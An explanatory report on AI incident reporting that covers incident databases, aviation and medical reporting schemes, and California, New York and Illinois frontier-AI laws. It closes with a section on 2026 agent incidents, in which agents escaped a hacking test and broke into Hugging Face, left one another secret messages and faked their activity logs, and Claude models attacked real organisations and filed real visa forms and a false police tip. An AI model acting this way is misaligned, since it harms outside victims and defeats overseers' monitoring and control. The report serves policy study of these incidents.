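The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely a harmful event is to reach the news and then the database. As a rough formula:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance of being recorded

If AI use grows by 25 per cent and the chance that an incident is recorded grows by 20 per cent, the number of recorded incidents grows by 50 per cent (1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5), even though AI has become no more dangerous to use. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that the AIID's figures grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. More harm per use might explain some of that growth, but it is impossible to tell how much from the count alone.

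A different OECD measure, incidents as a share of all AI news, has fallen. This is no better as a sign of safety, because the share would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about stock prices and product launches.

Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton noticed reports of fake political videos in Kosovo and searched back through the local press, and as a result at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. The raw numbers could give the impression that Kosovo, with fewer than two million people, had a tenth of the world's AI incidents that summer. Some of the added incidents were also years old, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the totals for past years keep changing.

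Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent rich countries, famous companies and English-language news, and to miss harm inside private organisations. They advise researchers not to compare safety rates without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven for robotaxis. General-purpose models have no obvious equivalent. A developer could count conversations, but their risk varies, from a request for a recipe to a task that gives an agent access to a bank account.

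### One fraud in two records

In November 2026 the OECD's monitor added the case of a man who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover of Touchstone Exploration. He hoped to move the share price, and a British court gave him a suspended prison sentence. The table compares the monitor's entry with one that follows the AIID's guide:

| Field | OECD monitor | Under the AIID's guide |
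|---|---|---|
| Type | Incident | Incident, if a source documents harm or near harm |
| Date | 10 November 2026 | The day he launched the false bid |
| System | "Content generation", with no power to act alone | ChatGPT, plus general classes such as chatbots |
| Developer | Not listed | OpenAI |
| User | Named only in the summary | The convicted man |
| Harmed party | "Business" | Touchstone, and investors if a source shows that they lost money |
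| Harm | Economic or property | Described in the text |
| Sentence | Part of the summary | A response to the incident |
| Principles at stake | Accountability, robustness and digital security | No such field |

The dates differ because the monitor uses the date of the news coverage, while the AIID uses the date of the harmful act. A researcher who combined the two collections could easily count the fraud twice, in different months or even years. Someone studying OpenAI's products could find the fraud through the AIID's developer field but would have to search the text of the monitor's entries.

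The type of event is also less certain than the monitor's label suggests. Its software-generated explanation contains both a claim that the forgeries led directly to financial harm and a later reference to "potential economic damage" to investors. An AIID editor would have to find out whether anybody had lost money and, if not, what stopped the fraud and whether the company's own costs were serious enough to count as harm.

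### A common form

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to reduce such differences with a shared vocabulary. Its paper *Adding structure to AI Harm* defines AI harm as harm, or potential harm, to an entity that is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The AI Incident Database also uses CSET questions to annotate its incidents. One question is whether tangible harm occurred and, if not, how close it came. A separate field in the database covers whether AI was involved. This separation lets researchers agree that someone was hurt even if they disagree about the cause.

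In a 2025 follow-up to their 2024 paper, Dixon and Frase, writing for CSET, turned to mandatory reports. They wanted each report to cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, the people or organisations affected, the circumstances, and technical data about the system. The technical data would add the most to what the public databases already hold, because journalists can rarely obtain a model's logs or find out which version was running.

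The OECD published its common reporting framework in the same year, with 29 criteria, only some of them mandatory. The monitor already uses several, including country, industry and affected stakeholders, and the OECD is developing a form through which people can submit incidents directly. The framework gives countries a common format but does not oblige any company to use it. Common fields would have solved only part of the Touchstone problem. Two databases can both have a "date" field and still record different days for the same incident, so they also need shared rules for filling in the fields.

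Researchers can also reclassify old records. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort AIID reports under five classification schemes. The team tested whether eight models were as consistent as expert human reviewers. However consistent a model is, it cannot supply facts that the original article left out.

### Who should have to report

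Dixon and Frase distinguish three kinds of incident report. Mandatory reports come from organisations legally required to report, voluntary reports come from people or organisations invited to report, and citizen reports come from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Dixon and Frase argue for combining all three, with national minimum requirements that each agency could adapt to its field.

Their best evidence comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary scheme received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the voluntary scheme asked for cases of death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, a narrower category than adverse events.

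The evidence that the mandatory reports made patients safer is weaker. After New York introduced new procedures based on its data, operations on the wrong patient or body part fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers this small, chance alone could produce such a drop. If the events were independent, the difference between the two years would typically vary by about √(25 + 17) ≈ 6.5 by chance, and the actual drop was 8.

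A mandatory scheme also needs someone to investigate incidents. Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. Separate regulators can turn its findings into rules. Crash investigators depend heavily on flight recorders and similar devices, so they also suggest exploring automatic data collection for AI. Without it, an investigator might have no record of what an AI agent did before it deleted a company's files.

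### Confidential reports in aviation

Suppose a pilot drifts from the assigned altitude but meets no other aircraft. The mistake could reveal a confusing instruction or a badly designed display, but the pilot may be the only person who noticed the mistake and has little reason to report it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots.

Since 1975, American aviation workers have been able to report safety incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system and has no power to discipline the workers. It removes details that could identify the reporter, and the Federal Aviation Administration cannot use the report for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The reporter also typically receives limited immunity. NASA then warns the industry about hazards the reports reveal. The system has received more than two million reports (Wei and Heim, 2025,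 *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*).

Near misses are valuable mainly because they give an industry many more cases to learn from than disasters do. Wei and Heim cite one estimate from medicine that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

Convergence Analysis credits the ASRS with drastically reducing the fatality rate in American aviation but gives no figures. The AI Incident Database reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, but that is five years before the ASRS existed, and the database attributes the improvement to decades of better safety systems and training. Wei and Heim have stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that the ASRS finds hazards and obtains information unavailable elsewhere. The ASRS has therefore probably made aviation safer, but the fall in deaths doesn't show by how much.

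The same design has also failed in the railway industry. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential scheme for reporting near misses and had NASA run it too, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Some of them later left because they thought it was ineffective.

AI developers might behave more like the railways, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes, but the AI industry has almost no unions, so an employee who reported a near miss at a laboratory would need protection from the employer as well as the regulator. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation for a US government workshop, suggests a de-identified channel for engineers and whistleblowers alongside a mandatory federal repository.

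### Learning or accountability

Wei and Heim looked for the conditions under which each design works. They chose nine American industries with well-established reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classified reporting systems in each industry by seven features drawn from the literature: the policy goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards.

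They found that the goal shapes most of the other choices. A system can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but few systems do both well. People who expect a fine will hide the mistakes from which others could learn. In simplified form, the usual pattern is:

| Choice | To learn from mistakes | To hold companies responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | A body without power to punish | A regulator |
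| Duty to report | Usually voluntary | Usually mandatory |
| Events | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mainly severe harm |
| Identity | Confidential or anonymous | Company known to the regulator |
| Result | Shared lessons | Audits, orders or penalties |

Mandatory reporting can change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that a duty to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent. The effect was weaker where the law exempted encrypted data, because companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also stolen the key. States that closed this gap saw complaints fall by about 13 per cent. Letting developers decide for themselves what counts as serious could weaken a duty to report AI incidents in the same way.

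These findings support separate channels for severe harm and near misses. They are weaker evidence that AI reporting will work at all, because Wei and Heim chose industries where reporting was already established and did not compare its costs and benefits with those of other policies.

Separate channels also have drawbacks. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlapped. A company could spend the first hours of an emergency working out whom to tell, and no agency would receive every report. Wei and Heim point to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center as a way to limit the confusion. It takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through a single contact point and passes each to the agency responsible.

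## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

At the end of 2024, no American state required frontier developers to register or to report incidents. California had come closest that year, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. It would have required developers to have a way to shut a large model down completely, and a written safety and security protocol, before they began training it. They would also have had to keep the full protocol for five years after withdrawing the model and let the Attorney General see it.

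After the veto, Newsom asked a working group of researchers for advice. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) the following June. The report's near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The legislature wrote a milder bill, SB 53, around these three priorities, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the country's first law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

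### Who has to report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other later changes by the developer. The threshold is the same as in Biden's order, and Northgate's fictional Heron 2 just exceeds it at 1.1 × 10^26. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the developer is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

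Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. Only large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency reports, and tell the state about risks from models they use internally. CalMatters (2025) wrote that the law only targets companies with $500 million in revenue, but that threshold applies to the additional duties, not to incident reporting.

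The legislature left the content of the framework largely to the companies. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects unreleased weights, but the company sets its own thresholds. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this approach "light-touch". Large developers are still legally required to comply with the frameworks they publish.

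A transparency report is a little like an entry in a model registry. It gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but it does not have to give the compute, number of parameters or training data. Each company posts its reports on its own website, so an official who wants a list of California's frontier models has to compile one from those websites, and the list will omit unreleased models.

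### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

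A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyber-attack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count as help.

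Suppose that each of these events involves Heron 2:

| Event | Must Northgate report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights, and nobody is hurt | No | A theft counts only if it results in death or injury |
| The model escapes Northgate's control and a technician is injured | Yes | One injury is enough |
| An unsupervised agent does $300 million of damage to a port's computers | Probably not | The damage is below $1 billion and nobody is hurt |
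| The model helps a user to design a biological weapon, and police arrest the user in time | Probably not | No harm has occurred |
| In ordinary use, the model falsifies its logs to hide from Northgate's monitoring | Yes, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | The rule on deception does not require harm |
| The model falsifies its logs in a test designed to provoke deception | No | The definition excludes such tests |

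The rule on deception requires developers to report a kind of near miss that the EU's definition of a serious incident does not cover. It exempts only tests meant to provoke deception, so a hacking test like the one from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would not automatically be exempt. But the developer judges whether the deception increased the risk of a catastrophe, and has an interest in deciding that it did not.

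The rule on stolen weights is the weakest of the four. Developers do not have to report the theft of a frontier model to California until it has hurt someone, and by then the thieves may have had the model for months. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must report such a theft within five days, whether or not it has hurt anyone.

### Deadlines and secrecy

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. It can amend a report when it learns more.

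Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can submit these reports. Officials must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The statute requires only four items in a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use. It does not require the model's name and version or the technical data that Dixon and Frase wanted.

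Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Attorney General or Cal OES may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The public gets an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the law will produce no official public figures on incidents in its first year.

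Those figures may be hard to keep both anonymous and useful. Only a few companies train models of this size, so an incident summary detailed enough for other developers to learn from may also reveal which company was involved. Aviation's confidential scheme covers thousands of airports and pilots, which makes it harder to identify who filed a report.

### Risks inside the company

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing. They give California some information about unreleased models, which McKernon and colleagues' registry would not have covered.

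How much officials learn depends on what the company has assessed. Its framework must explain how it handles internal risks, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, but a company that promises one brief assessment a year will have little to summarise. The statute requires only a summary of the assessment, so the company does not have to submit the underlying test results.

Employees are a second source of information. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the Attorney General or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee might therefore alert the state to a risk that the company never assessed, or assessed but did not report. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

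### The first year of SB 53

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a long guide to implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims.

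In SB 53's first year, the risks became less hypothetical. The report cites models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission, and it predicts more such incidents. It calls the law a critical first step but says California will also need to strengthen the people and institutions that evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It leaves some basic choices to the state during implementation, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

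The first two recommendations concern the "verify" part of "trust but verify", and SB 53 provides little verification. Cal OES must review incident reports, but the statute does not require it to test models or inspect a company's records. If a company's framework promises a weapons test, no state official routinely checks that the company ran it.

Singer, Cuéllar and Klaus all worked on the 2025 report behind SB 53, so they are judging how their own ideas were implemented. The Carnegie report also discloses that one of its writers has since joined Cal OES and that Cuéllar has joined Anthropic. These ties are a reason to give the report's praise less weight, but they are little reason to doubt its request for more checks on companies.

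### New York registers the developer

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

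The amendments brought the act close to SB 53, with the same thresholds and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds the required frameworks and transparency reports identical. The amendments also removed a useful provision that covered a model made by distillation if the developer spent at least $5 million on it, as Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* explains. Distillation transfers the abilities of a frontier model to a smaller one. The smaller model can be capable with far less than 10^26 operations, and the amended act does not cover it.

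New York added a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a register of developers. Under the text from the New York State Senate, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The second condition prevents a company from delaying its report by prolonging its investigation. Reports go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator.

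No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement. It contains:

- the company's name and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices
- its owners, meaning anyone with at least 5 per cent of a private company (now or in the past five years) or at least 50 per cent of a publicly traded one
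- three people whom officials can contact

The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes. It also pays a share of DIGIT's costs. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

New York launched an online registration portal in November 2026, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that large developers must send their summaries of internal risks within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless they agree on another schedule. DIGIT is new, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported its first full-time hire in September, about two months before the portal opened, although other staff of the financial regulator were already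 working on the act.

### A company is not a model

Northgate's statement would give DIGIT the names of its owners and a phone contact. It would not mention Heron 2, how much compute was used to train it, or how many frontier models the company has. If Northgate trained a much more capable Heron 3 next year, that alone would not require it to file a new statement.

Officials can use New York's register to identify a company and serve legal papers on it, but not to identify the models that a new duty should cover. They would have to find those models through transparency reports, which leave out unreleased models, or through the quarterly summaries, which cover only risks that the developer has assessed.

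DIGIT could narrow the difference without a new law. The act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" and lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements. DIGIT could ask for a list of models with their training compute, which would turn the register of companies into a simple model registry.

The act does not require a company to pass a review before DIGIT accepts its statement, so the register is not a licence in Guha and colleagues' sense. The penalties are modest for companies of this size. DIGIT can charge $1,000 for each day without a statement, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of any company that has to register. The Attorney General can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document or report an incident, and up to $3 million for each later failure. Smaller developers must also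 report incidents, but these larger penalties apply only to large developers.

### Incidents that no frontier developer can see

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's rules cover too few of the systems that can cause trouble. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that openly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer may never learn what it did and so have nothing to report.

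They would choose which AI systems to cover by how much the systems can do on their own, where people use them and which tools they control, and would extend reporting to the other companies in the supply chain. This is a better way to find dangerous agents than counting training operations, but it would be much harder to administer. New York now has to supervise a few companies that know the law covers them, and rules based on use could add thousands that don't realize they are covered. A voluntary reporting channel with a simple form would be a more realistic start for these businesses, and the RAISE Act already lets the public report incidents to DIGIT.

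Matias and Zhang also say that the act requires regular audits, but they link to an older version of the bill. The amended act has no such requirement.

### New York's own tests

When the portal opened, Hochul also launched a state centre at Binghamton University to test AI models. Its staff of about 80 researchers will use computers from Empire AI, a public-private partnership. Greg Morrisett, a co-chair, told CBS News that they would work on problems such as stopping agents from escaping their test environments. The Paypers reports that the centre will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

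New York set up its testers before companies had finished registering, so it did not need the register to know which companies to examine. The testers can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The RAISE Act will give them more documents to read but no access to unreleased models. Even a register that listed every model would not provide that access. The state would need the power to evaluate models itself, as the European Commission has.

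### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, but with independent audits of whether companies comply. The audits will be annual and begin in 2028.

The auditors will mainly compare a company's conduct with its own safety framework, so the framework has to exist before the audit. Incident reports are less important. They may show an auditor where to look first, but an auditor can check whether a company tested its model for weapons risks as promised even if the company has never had an incident. A company whose framework promises little should pass easily.

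In 2026 California passed two laws on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405, which provide for a register of AI auditors rather than of models or developers. The register may help with the shortage of independent auditors that Guha and colleagues described, since a company or regulator could at least see who is available. But SB 53 does not require an audit. A large developer only has to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and state in its transparency reports how far they were involved.

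### Why reporting came before audits

| Date | State | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | All | No duty on frontier developers to report incidents or register |
| 1 January 2026 | California | Frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, summaries of internal risks |
| November 2026 | New York | Registration of large developers opens |
| 1 January 2027 | New York | Deadline to register, frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
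| 1 January 2027 | Illinois | Duties similar to California's |
| 1 January 2027 | California | First annual summary of incidents, first review of the law's thresholds |
| 1 January 2028 | New York | First annual report by DIGIT |
| 2028 | Illinois | Annual independent audits |

The dates are consistent with the claim that governments need reports before they can require audits. California's legislators explained in the findings at the start of SB 53 that they wanted reports because voluntary disclosure had been inconsistent, and because prompt reports would let the government respond if models developed threatening abilities. They added that smaller developers may need further legislation later. But they did not mention audits or give a reason to delay them.

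The closest thing to a reason is the evidence dilemma in the Carnegie report. If nobody knows which precautions work, it makes sense to collect evidence before requiring any of them. This is a good argument against detailed safety standards but a weaker one against audits, which would produce better evidence than a company's unchecked account.

The legislative history suggests a less principled explanation, which is that reporting was what remained in California and New York after each governor objected to something stronger. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, with duties that began before training, without first collecting a year of reports. It turned to transparency only after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid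 Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the amended act does not. Governor Hochul objected that the duties were unclear, not that incident data was lacking.

### The case for one national rule

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". Hochul signed the first RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the New York and Illinois laws are still due to take effect in January 2027.

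Developers have a reasonable case for a single rule. They sell the same model in every state, and the RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, so one state can in effect regulate the whole industry. If fifty states each wrote their own definitions, companies would face overlapping rules, as they already do for cybersecurity in America. California's legislators seem to value uniformity too, since SB 53 overrides any rules on catastrophic AI risks that the state's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025.

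So far the differences between states are small. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York copied most of it. Suppose Northgate's engineers find strong evidence on 1 March 2027 that Heron 2 has falsified its logs in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, and confirm it on 10 March. Northgate must report to New York by 4 March. Its California deadline is 16 March if finding the first evidence counts as "discovering" the incident, and 25 March if discovering it means confirming it. Northgate can investigate once, meet the New York deadline and send California much the same report on the same day.

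The more serious objection to overriding state laws is that there is no federal duty to replace them. CNA reported in September 2026 that no federal system generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. Publicly traded companies have to disclose a cyber-attack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and other laws cover leaks of personal data, but a company that notices alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone. Several bills in Congress, including the Frontier Act, would impose new duties. If Congress overrode the state laws before passing one of these bills, frontier developers would again have no general duty to report.

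The state laws already contain a way to avoid duplicate reports. Cal OES can designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and developers can comply with that rule instead. DIGIT can do the same, but it must receive a copy of each report when the federal authorities do. Congress could therefore give developers a single reporting procedure without overriding the states, if its rule were about as strict as theirs.

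## The 2026 agent incidents as a test of reporting rules

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to do tasks with little supervision. In 2026 agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems, or submitted forms on live government websites, while their developers were training or testing them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of a security company. His own tally of such actions is over 80. About half of the disclosed cases affected someone outside the company. California and the EU both had reporting duties by then, so the cases show which incidents officials learned about through those duties and which they did not.

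### How the agents reached outside systems

The best-known case began as an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers, to measure their full ability. It told the models to hack, but only inside the test, which ran in an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service for fetching software. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them pass the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had set up, and 700 joined the attack.

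In Anthropic's first three cases, its model Claude could reach real systems without escaping its test environment, because a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the evaluation had left the test machines online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company had told Claude it was working in a simulation without internet access. Claude attacked real organisations as if they were part of the exercise.

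Other cases involved no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice version failed to load, so the model found and submitted the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, and the department processed none of them.

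Another Claude model was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It sent a tip claiming to remember someone who matched a description. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not expressly banned submitting forms, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. The police found the tip marked as spam.

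The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. A reporting rule that covered only escapes from sealed environments would therefore miss much of what happened, including Anthropic's first three break-ins.

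### Who found out, and when

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to an authority | Publication | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into one outside system | January | August | Unclear | September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over a German website | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Reuters |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | About four months later | Google confirmed it |
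| OpenAI agents breach Australia's Medicare portal | June | Unclear | September, 84 days after the breach | By October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | By 16 July (Hugging Face), days later (OpenAI) | EU and law enforcement, dates unclear | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
| Claude models break into three organisations | Before late July | Late July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
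| Meta agents enter outside systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Within days of OpenAI's disclosure | Meta |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Claude files visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Unclear | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic |

Anthropic did not know about the fake murder tip for the first 72 days, and told Philadelphia's police nine days after finding it. The police criticised a delay of about two months, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes it as time the company took to report. Hoefer uses the case to distinguish several "clocks" in an incident. If California's law had covered the tip, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline, because that runs from discovery. It would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline. Neither deadline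 would have shortened the 72 days before discovery, which were most of the delay.

A company can miss an incident even when it is searching for one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of old test records that began after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts, according to SecurityWeek, but left out a separate batch. Anthropic discovered a January break-in in that batch in August, while compiling material for METR, a research group investigating the incidents. The outside inquiry therefore helped uncover an incident before it had produced a report.

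Outsiders were also first in two of the OpenAI cases. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and published an account before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own test. Reuters connected OpenAI to the German website. In July KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Meta disclosed its incidents shortly afterwards, and Google later confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

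Victims who are notified late can also lose evidence. According to TechRadar, organisations typically keep system logs for 90 days, so Australian officials who heard from OpenAI after 84 days might have had six days left to save theirs. If Gemini's victims first heard of the breach after four months, their logs from May could already have been deleted.

### Why California did not require a report

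Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack falls outside three of them because it did too little harm:

- **Access to model weights.** The agents attacked another company, and no death or injury followed from anyone taking or altering the weights of OpenAI's models.
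- **Catastrophic risk.** The agents did carry out a cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight, which the law names as one route to catastrophe. But the attack did not reach the law's thresholds for casualties or damage.
- **Loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody died or suffered an injury.

The state's conclusion is more doubtful for the fourth kind, deception of the developer, which does not require harm. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A hacking test is not automatically exempt, although KQED and Mission Local both describe the law as excluding incidents in evaluations.

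The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that agents trying to pass a test are far from killing 50 people. But hundreds of agents hid their activity while attacking another company, which seems to be fairly good evidence that the risk did materially increase. Snow gave his answer before the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their report on the attack in late August, so officials have reason to reconsider this question.

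The requirement of actual harm was a deliberate choice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) says the bill was narrowed in part by limiting some categories of incident to those that result in harm. San Francisco Public Press reported that New York's legislature originally passed a broader test, which made an incident reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The Hugging Face attack would have met that test more easily. The amended RAISE Act adopts California's four categories instead, so from January New York will probably not require a report of a similar attack either.

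State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. California's Attorney General has since announced an investigation. He could open it without a report under SB 53, but only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had published what happened.

### What the notice to the EU set in motion

OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Under the Code of Practice, OpenAI must follow its first report with updates and a final report. The notice also gave the Commission a specific incident to ask about in November.

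It did not automatically lead to an outside investigation. GovAI points out that EU rules do not require one, nor do they require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with the rest of the industry. Even if the Commission tested the model itself, the results would not show why OpenAI's staff failed to stop the agents.

METR and Redwood conducted their inquiry with OpenAI's permission and within limits that OpenAI set. According to Mission Local, the investigators could study the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore covers the agents in much more detail than the company. A mandatory investigation would be most valuable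 for answering the questions that OpenAI excluded.

### GovAI's remedies

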